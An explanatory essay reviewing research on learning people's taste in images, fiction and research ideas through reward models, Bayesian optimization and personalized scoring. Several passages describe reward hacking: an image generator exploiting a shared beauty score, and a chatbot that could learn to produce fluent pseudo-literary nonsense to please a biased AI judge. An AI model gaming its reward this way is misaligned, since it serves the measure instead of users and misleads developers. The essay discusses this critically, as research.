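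Another weakness is that the study uses an AI judge as its standard of truth. The judge's ratings agreed well with people's, with a weighted kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But another language model, GPT-5-Chat, agreed with the judge only 85.3 percent of the time, about as often as PickScore did. Small differences between models in the table therefore tell us little, though HPSv3's 38 percent is too low for errors of that size to explain. The judge had also written the prompts, using descriptions of bad pictures from a rating guide. No artist or user had asked for these images, so the study tests whether models follow unusual instructions and doesn't show whether they satisfy people with unusual tastes.

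### When the score replaces the value

Guo and colleagues connect their results to value capture, an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. A person starts with a rich and subtle value, such as being fit or learning about the world. An institution or device then offers a simple version of it, such as a step count or a grade average. The simple version is so clear and easy to compare that the person starts making decisions by it instead of the original value. According to Guo and colleagues, Nguyen warns that the goal of the activity changes and that the person lets whoever designed the measure partly decide what matters.

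They argue that a score for beauty is a classic case of value capture. The score does simplify a rich value, but a generator trained on HPSv3 has no richer value to lose, so what happens to it is ordinary reward hacking. Value capture happens to people, such as developers who begin to think a generator is better because its score is higher, or users who come to find anything unpolished amateurish.

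Testing with fresh raters can detect reward hacking because they still dislike the bad pictures. But if the score has already changed the raters' taste, they will approve of the pictures and the test won't detect the problem. Tacit preferences may be especially easy to capture, since people who can't say what they like have no stated preference to compare with the score.

### Choosing the next question

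Learning each person's taste separately avoids a shared score, but few people will sit through thousands of comparisons. Preferential Bayesian optimization reduces the number by choosing each comparison carefully. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (Brochu, Cora and de Freitas, 2010) describes the method. For every possible picture, the method keeps an estimate $\mu$ of how much the person would like it and the uncertainty $\sigma$ of that estimate. It assumes that similar pictures have similar scores, so each vote also changes the estimates for pictures the person hasn't seen.

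The method shows the person the current favorite, with estimated score $\mu^+$, next to the picture with the highest expected improvement:

$$\mathrm{EI}=(\mu-\mu^+)\,\Phi(Z)+\sigma\,\phi(Z),\qquad Z=\frac{\mu-\mu^+}{\sigma},$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of $Z$. This is the average amount by which the new picture would beat the favorite, counting it as zero whenever the new picture is worse.

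Suppose someone is adjusting the warmth of a portrait's colors on a scale from 0 to 100. Their favorite so far has a warmth of 50 and an estimated score of 1.0. The table shows three candidates for the next question.

| Warmth | Estimated score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 75 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 100 | −0.50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

The portrait at 55 has the best estimate, but it can hardly be much better than the favorite. The one at 100 is the most uncertain, but it is probably garish. The next question is therefore about the portrait at 75, even though the person will probably like it slightly less than the favorite.

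Suppose the favorite's score is known and the person's impression of each portrait varies with a standard deviation of 0.2. Thurstone's formula then gives a 38 percent chance that the person picks the warmer portrait. If they do, its estimated score rises from 0.80 to 1.34, it becomes the new favorite, and the estimates for warmths of 70 and 80 rise too. If they don't, its estimate falls to 0.47, and the next question will probably be about cooler colors.

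Brochu and colleagues tested the method with five people, who had to find a target picture among 38 images of materials such as metals and plastics. At each step, they clicked whichever of two images looked more like the target. On average, they needed 8.6 clicks with expected improvement, 17.9 when the method always asked about the most uncertain image, and 18.4 when the second image was random. But these people had the target in front of them. Someone looking for a portrait they like has no such fixed standard, and might need more clicks or never settle.

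More recent work tries to reduce the number of questions further by starting from what other people liked. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) uses earlier users' choices to speed up the first part of a new user's search.

### Comfort in an exoskeleton

Engineers have also used people's choices to tune exoskeletons, motorized frames that move the wearer's legs. The gait depends on settings such as step length and height. Wearers can feel that one gait is more comfortable than another without knowing which setting made the difference, so they try two gaits and say which they prefer.

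Choosing questions carefully is even more valuable here than with pictures, because the wearer has to walk before each answer and compare the second gait with a memory of the first. But comfort is a relatively clear goal, since the wearer's own feeling is the standard, whether or not other people would agree.

### When the prompt can't get any closer

*Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to image generators. In its hypothetical example, a woman wants a picture of the street where she grew up. After several prompts she has a picture that is close and can't describe what is still wrong, but she can tell which of several new pictures is closer.

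Their method, MultiBO, shows her four pictures at a time for 50 rounds. It shifts, stretches or bends some of the generator's internal features early in denoising, without changing the generator's weights. These adjustments have far fewer settings than the picture has pixels, which makes the search manageable. Four pictures worked much better than two, because each choice carried more information. Six were only slightly better than four, and ten were worse, apparently because people chose less reliably.

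In the experiments, the person guiding the search could see a real target picture. Afterwards, 30 volunteers picked the results closest to each target. MultiBO's win rate was 70.8 percent. The next best method, at 31.8 percent, replaced the person with an automatic measure of similarity that had direct access to the target. Another method that also used human choices reached 15.6 percent.

Surprisingly, people guided the search better than a program that could measure the distance to the target. But the target was an existing picture, and Rajagopalan and colleagues found that the search could stall when all four options seemed equally good or bad. That may happen more often when the target is only a vague memory. Fifty rounds is also a lot of work for one picture.

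### Learning a taste that carries over to new pictures

MultiBO starts again with each picture. Other researchers try to learn a person's taste once and apply it to every later prompt. New users of ViPer, an early method of this kind, write comments on a set of pictures. A language model turns the comments into a list of visual attributes, which steer the generator. This is convenient, but it relies on people explaining what they like, which they may not be able to do when a preference is tacit.

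Its successors mostly learn from the pictures themselves. *PreferThinker* (2025) describes a model that looks at pictures a user liked and writes a profile of five visual attributes. The researchers trained it on invented users and admit that the profiles may miss subtler parts of real taste. *Premier* (2026) describes a method that represents each user as a mixture of learned tastes, using eight pictures the user liked. Human experts preferred its results to those of ViPer and other methods, but they had to infer each user's taste from six pictures, and the users themselves didn't judge. ViPer was also given machine-written captions instead of users' comments, so the comparison probably understates how well ViPer works.

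*Personalize at Test Time* describes a simpler approach. It gives each user their own weights for a set of existing reward scores:

$$s_u(x,c)=\sum_k\lambda_{u,k}\,r_k(x,c),$$

where $r_k$ is the $k$-th score for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, and $\lambda_{u,k}$ is how much it counts for user $u$. A few choices can be enough because there are only a few weights to learn. On real users from Pick-a-Pic, the weighted sum predicted choices better than any single score did. But it can only recombine qualities that the existing scores already measure, so it can't represent a liking for something that none of them detects.

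### Fifteen ratings from a new user

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of personal taste. The researchers collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated pictures from roughly 200 people, with about 15 people rating each picture. Their reward model, PAMELA, takes in the picture, the prompt, the rater's age and other background details, and a list of numbers representing the rater's taste.

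A new user has no such list, so PAMELA estimates one from 15 rated pictures. It averages CLIP-like descriptions of the pictures, giving more weight to those rated highly. Then it finds the five earlier users with the most similar averages and blends their lists. As in the two-group example, a few answers are enough if the new user resembles earlier users.

For new users, PAMELA picked the higher-rated of two pictures 66.3 percent of the time, compared with 64.3 percent for HPSv3, which gives everyone the same answer. This small gain may not come from personalization, because PAMELA had trained on ratings of similar pictures and HPSv3 had not.

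Pairs on which two users disagreed provide a better test. If one prefers the first picture and the other prefers the second, a shared score must be right about one user and wrong about the other, so its accuracy is 50 percent. PAMELA was right 61.4 percent of the time for people whose earlier ratings it had trained on, but only 55.2 percent for new users, so having fifteen ratings from a new user improved its predictions only slightly. Prediction was difficult partly because people often gave two pictures almost the same rating. When Maerten and colleagues left out these near-ties, PAMELA's accuracy on ordinary pairs rose to almost 80 percent.

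They also checked whether people liked the pictures. A language model wrote 20 variations of a prompt, FLUX.2 generated a picture from each, and PAMELA picked the one it predicted a particular user would like best. The process repeated up to five times. Six users then compared pictures made for them, pictures made for the other five, and pictures from the original prompts, without knowing which was which.

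On a chess-style rating scale, pictures made for the person judging them scored 1065, those made for someone else 1038, and the originals 1016. At those first two scores, a picture made for the viewer would beat one made for another user about 54 percent of the time. Pictures selected with HPSv3 scored 959, below the originals, so choosing by a shared score made the pictures worse. All six users had contributed to PAMELA's training data, for which people rated 365 pictures on average. The benefit would probably be smaller for someone who has rated only 15.

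Nearly half of PAMELA's improvement over the original pictures, 22 of 49 points, therefore doesn't depend on knowing the viewer's own taste. People's tastes overlap a good deal, and a better shared model can capture that overlap. But the study covered only six people and 18 prompts, and someone with rarer tastes could gain much more than the average suggests.

Personal data can also reveal whose taste a shared model has learned. When Maerten and colleagues steered pictures toward the average taste of different age groups, the pictures for younger people had more saturated colors. They suspect that reward models favor saturation because of who rated the pictures used to train them. That is plausible, and Guo and colleagues note that 89 percent of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. But the evidence comes from PAMELA's predictions about age groups, so the explanation still needs a direct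 test in which older and younger people compare the same pictures.

### A taste that would have changed

A model that predicts someone's taste well may also keep that taste from developing. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing methods for often assuming that a user's profile never changes. Suppose a personal generator learns that a student likes lush portraits and stops showing austere ones. The student might have come to love austere portraits within two years, but hardly sees any. The student keeps choosing among lush portraits, and each choice reinforces the old profile.

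The choices may also strengthen the taste, because people tend to like something more when they think they chose it. A shared generator can narrow taste too, but it at least shows people pictures that appeal to someone else.

Expected improvement doesn't solve this problem if the method treats taste as fixed. Suppose the student has rejected austere portraits so often that their estimated score is 0, with an uncertainty of 0.2, while the favorite scores 1.0. Their expected improvement is practically zero, so the method will never show one again. A developer could let the uncertainty grow with the time since the student last judged one. Once the uncertainty reached 1.0, the expected improvement would be 0.08, slightly more than for the cautious change in warmth from 50 to 55, and an austere portrait might appear again.

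The evidence for this danger is indirect, because neither PAMELA nor MultiBO followed its participants long enough to see whether their tastes changed. A test would need to give some people a personal generator and others a more varied one, then compare what both groups like a year later. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the people with personal generators might be happy with their lush portraits and couldn't tell us about a taste they didn't acquire.

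## Do the same methods and failures appear in writing and research judgment?

Many readers can tell that one story is better than another without being able to say why. But a story takes minutes to read, while a picture takes a second or two to view, and the value of a research idea may not be clear for years. Because votes on stories and research ideas are slow to collect, researchers often use judgments that people made for some other purpose.

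### Upvotes on short stories

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took their votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write stories in response to prompts and upvote the ones they like. Because a story can collect more upvotes just by being online longer, the researchers paired two stories only if the one with clearly more upvotes had been posted later. The story with more upvotes still had the longer text in 65 percent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length favored neither side. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

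Cleaning the vote data helped more than adding to it. A small reward model trained on about a million pairs not balanced for length reached at most 70 percent accuracy on the test, and it usually picked the longer story. Another, trained on 395,000 pairs with no control for posting time, reached at most 65 percent.

The best reward model trained on the cleaned pairs used the Bradley–Terry formula and predicted 78 percent of the test votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from early 2025 with no training specific to the task, predicted 73 percent. A trained model that only named the better story also reached 78 percent, but having it write out its reasoning first lowered this to 72 percent.

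To check the reward model's scores on new readers, Fein and colleagues had GPT models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. They chose the highest-scoring story 57 percent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 percent. The researchers see this as confirmation that the reward model works on new stories. The result shows some agreement, but the best and worst of 64 stories should be one of the easiest pairs to tell apart. The upvotes may reflect a taste particular to the forum, where winning stories often had a twist or a clever punchline.

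### What is left when neither text has mistakes

Some of a reward model's accuracy may come from detecting errors. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to remove that advantage with WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in genres from poetry to advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded about 15 percent of them for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, mainly for creativity and style. The benchmark includes only pairs that at least two of three annotators ranked in the same order, with scores at least a point apart and lengths that were not too different.

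| Reward model | Reasons before judging | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | no | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | no | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | no | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | no | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging style requires reasoning, but it compares the average for models that only output a score, 52.7 percent, with the best result for a reasoning model, 81.8 percent. The six results for reasoning models average about 65 percent, or 58 without the best model. AceMath, one of the score-only models, was built to grade mathematics, so its failure on fiction is unsurprising. Its English results are almost identical to Skywork-Gemma's in all eight genres, which may be a copying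 error. General-purpose models did not benefit from reasoning. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, was right on 48 percent of the English pairs.

*LitBench* gives better evidence on this question because it trained models with and without reasoning on the same votes, and the models with reasoning did worse. The score-only models in *Beyond Correctness* were trained on other data and then tested on creative writing. The most likely explanation for their poor results is that they had seen too few votes about style. This would match Ma and colleagues' finding that, for images, a better starting model barely helped when the votes stayed the same.

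*Beyond Correctness* also reports large differences between genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18 percent on Chinese poetry and 62 percent on Chinese role-playing. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so the 18 percent is probably 2 pairs out of 11. Differences like these are not good evidence of a different taste for each genre.

### A preference for the familiar

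Chatbots also have a version of the harbor problem, in which every picture is a golden sunrise. Someone who asks for a joke about coffee five times may get the same joke five times. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favor text that is familiar and easy to predict. They model the reward for text $y$ and prompt $x$ as

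$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

leaving out a noise term. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the text really is, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the original language model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty gives

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

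Suppose the original model tells four equally funny coffee jokes 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. Without typicality bias, training doesn't change these shares, because all four jokes get the same score. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and the shares become 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent. If $\alpha$ is four times $\beta$, the most familiar joke gets 79 percent and the rarest less than 0.1 percent. The sunrise in the harbor example took over because it had the highest score, but here one joke takes over even though all four are equally good. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the bias adds the most to the scores of jokes the original model already told most often.

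To look for the bias, the researchers used chatbot answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs with equal correctness ratings and measured how predictable each answer was to two language models that had not been trained on preferences. The more predictable answer tended to be rated more helpful, and each standard deviation of difference in predictability raised the odds of this by 42 to 47 percent.

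The direction of this effect is convincing, but its size and cause are less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clear answer may be both more predictable and more helpful. The test also used the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the total for the whole text. The measured $\alpha$ of about 0.6 must therefore be divided by the number of tokens before it is used in the formula, which gives about 0.006 for a text of 100 tokens. The ratings were for helpfulness, so the bias could be stronger or weaker when people judge stories.

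*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for five jokes along with the probability of each. The paper had people rate how different the two outputs in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
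| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for five jokes at once. For poems and stories, most of it came from asking for the probabilities. People judged only the variety, and an AI model judged the quality.

Other researchers blame the training method more than the raters. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* attributes the sameness to the KL penalty, which it says makes a model give too much weight to majority opinions. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on examples preserved variety and DPO reduced it. The raters and the training method could both be responsible, since the formula above requires a biased reward and training that amplifies it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models have the opposite problem, producing more variety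 than the text they are meant to match, and that further training on examples can correct either error.

### Trained writers and ordinary readers

Raters' taste also depends on how much they know about writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US graduate writing programs to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, which included 20 sample passages by the author being imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

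In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The study reports odds ratios, which here equal $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$ if readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$. The table converts them into the share of choices that went to the AI.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
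|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Ordinary readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| Ordinary readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

Before fine-tuning, the trained writers' judgments of quality would have pushed a reward model in the opposite direction from the ordinary readers' judgments. The more confident an AI detector was that a machine had written an excerpt, the less likely the trained writers were to choose it, and clichés explained about 16 percent of that effect. The ordinary readers did not penalize machine-sounding text. Fine-tuning removed most of the signs of machine writing, and the share of AI excerpts that the detector identified fell from 97 to 3 percent.

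Fine-tuning here trained the models to imitate books, without a reward model or votes. A novelist's collected works contain thousands of examples of a taste that the novelist might not be able to describe. Learning from them produced text that both groups preferred to the human imitations, at a median cost of $81 per author. The AI was compared only with other people's imitations, so the result doesn't show that it wrote better than the original authors. The models also date from 2024, and 450-word excerpts give little evidence about whether a whole novel would be coherent.

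### Should a model learn from experts or from everyone?

The experts' choices are easier to learn from because the experts agree with each other more. When they judged the quality of excerpts from the AI models without fine-tuning, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for ordinary readers. At a kappa of 0.08, two ordinary readers agreed only about 55 percent of the time. By the formula for the limit set by disagreement, no shared reward model could then predict more than about two thirds of their choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the ordinary readers' low agreement to diverse tastes, but some readers may have had no preference. No one judged the same pair twice, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

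The experts' agreement doesn't make them right, though. They had trained in similar programs, which could have given them the same prejudices. Most books are also written for ordinary readers, who may judge differently. In a New York Times quiz that the study cites, more than 86,000 people compared AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's.

The strongest reason to listen to experts is that they may notice early what other readers would notice later. A cliché can please someone in a single excerpt and annoy them by the tenth chapter. If experts do notice such problems early, their judgment would be a quicker substitute for a long test with ordinary readers, but nobody has shown that they do. A direct test would be to give ordinary readers a whole book in each style and ask which one they finished.

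The study also required participants to explain every choice in two or three sentences. In the jam and poster experiments, giving reasons changed what people chose, and people with more art training seemed less affected. The request for reasons could therefore explain some of the difference between the two groups. Repeating part of the study without that request would be an inexpensive way to check.

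### Nonsense that sounds literary

Developers who can't afford human readers often use a language model as the judge. According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), the researcher Christoph Heilig found that OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even with reasoning turned on.

This resembles the faint texture that raises a portrait's score without making it more appealing. Unusual images and abstract phrases probably occur more often in the admired prose in a language model's training data than in the ordinary prose, so they may be a good sign of quality until a writer produces them on purpose. A chatbot trained to score well with such a judge could learn to write sentences that sound profound but mean nothing. Heilig's result shows that the judges have this weakness, but not how much it has affected any chatbot's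 training. Measuring that would require training a model against one of these judges and showing the results to people. Repeating Heilig's ratings with current models would show whether newer judges still have this weakness.

### Predicting which papers scientists will cite

Scientists also rely on taste to decide which problems are worth working on. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to learn this taste from citations. They made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and predicted which paper had more citations. They trained the model with GRPO, giving it a reward of 1 for each correct answer.

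The table shows the results for their most accurate model, SciJudge-Qwen3-30B. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both the original and reversed order, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers like those in training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
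| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a much more general model, scored 81.6 percent on the first test. Training still improved results when the two papers were linked to the same faculty member or covered very similar topics, so the trained model had learned more than which authors and subjects are popular.

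Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version as a reward model to train another model to propose research ideas. Each idea's reward was the share of rival ideas it beat from the same prompt. Three general-purpose language models picked the trained model's ideas over the original model's 81.5 percent of the time. But the figure was 73.0 percent when the reward came from a judge that hadn't been trained on citations, so learning from citations accounts for only a small part of the improvement. No scientist rated the ideas, nobody carried them out, and Heilig's finding is a reason to be careful about trusting AI judges on impressive-sounding text.

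### Why citations are not a considered opinion

Citations have one advantage over clicks on pictures: they come from people who had time to read the work and a use for it. In that respect, they are closer to asking whether someone still has a poster on their wall. The model's success on peer-review scores also shows that citations overlap with what reviewers think.

But a citation shows that someone used or mentioned a paper, not that they thought it was good. Researchers cite a standard dataset because everyone else does, and they cite a mistaken paper to correct it. A brilliant paper on a problem that few people study will get few citations, and some important papers are ignored for years. The model was instructed to predict "which paper has a higher citation count", and in a published example its reasoning included citation momentum. Considering momentum is sensible when predicting citations,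 but a scientist deciding what to work on would be asking a different question. Choosing projects by predicted citations would also be a clear case of value capture.

A total of citations hides disagreement too. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare research proposals, and found that they often preferred opposite proposals when one was stronger on some criteria and weaker on others. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and learns how much each researcher cares about them:

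$$U=w\cdot x+\sum_r a_r\,\phi_r.$$

Here $x$ is the difference between two proposals' scores, and $w$ is the researcher's weights. Each $\phi_r$ is a rule that applies only in some cases, and $a_r$ is its strength. If $U$ is positive, the system predicts that the researcher will choose the first proposal. The system starts with weights for an average taste, learned from later evidence such as how the community received the work, and then adjusts them to fit 15 comparisons by the researcher.

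The conditional rules deal with part of Sibley's objection to lists of features. For example, a rule can count novelty in favor of a proposal with a solid method and against one that rests on a guess, which a fixed weight can't do. Fan and colleagues report that the rules captured conflicting preferences that weights alone missed, and that people went on to explore more of the proposals their personalized rankings put first. The study had only seven quantum researchers, with 15 comparisons each, so it is stronger evidence that scientists' tastes differ than of how well a system can learn them. *TIGER* (2026) applies the same idea to generating proposals, tailoring them to a researcher's taste.

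### Which problems are particular to text?

Most of the failures seen in images have close counterparts in text. Reward models for text learn voters' incidental preferences, such as a liking for longer stories, just as those for images learn to favor saturated color or attractive faces. Typical answers crowd out equally good ones, and pooled scores hide differences in what people want. Ordinary readers approved of prose that experts found full of clichés. This may be an example of a quick vote differing from a judgment made on a second look, though that study compared different people, not the same people over time.

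Raters can reject a portrait with a six-fingered hand in a second, but they have to follow a paragraph's argument to discover that it means nothing, and fluent sentences make that effort seem unnecessary. Fresh raters in a hurry are therefore a weaker safeguard for text than for images. They need enough time to read, and asking them what the passage says would help show whether they understood it.

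The same language model can also easily both write and judge. An image generator and its reward model are usually different kinds of model with different weaknesses, but a chatbot and an AI judge may come from the same company and be trained on much of the same text. The judge may then reward the chatbot's habits because it learned similar patterns.

Unlike pictures, research ideas can be tested by carrying them out. An experiment can fail however elegant the proposal looked, and the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But it doesn't show whether the question was worth asking, so the standard for that is still the researchers' own judgment.
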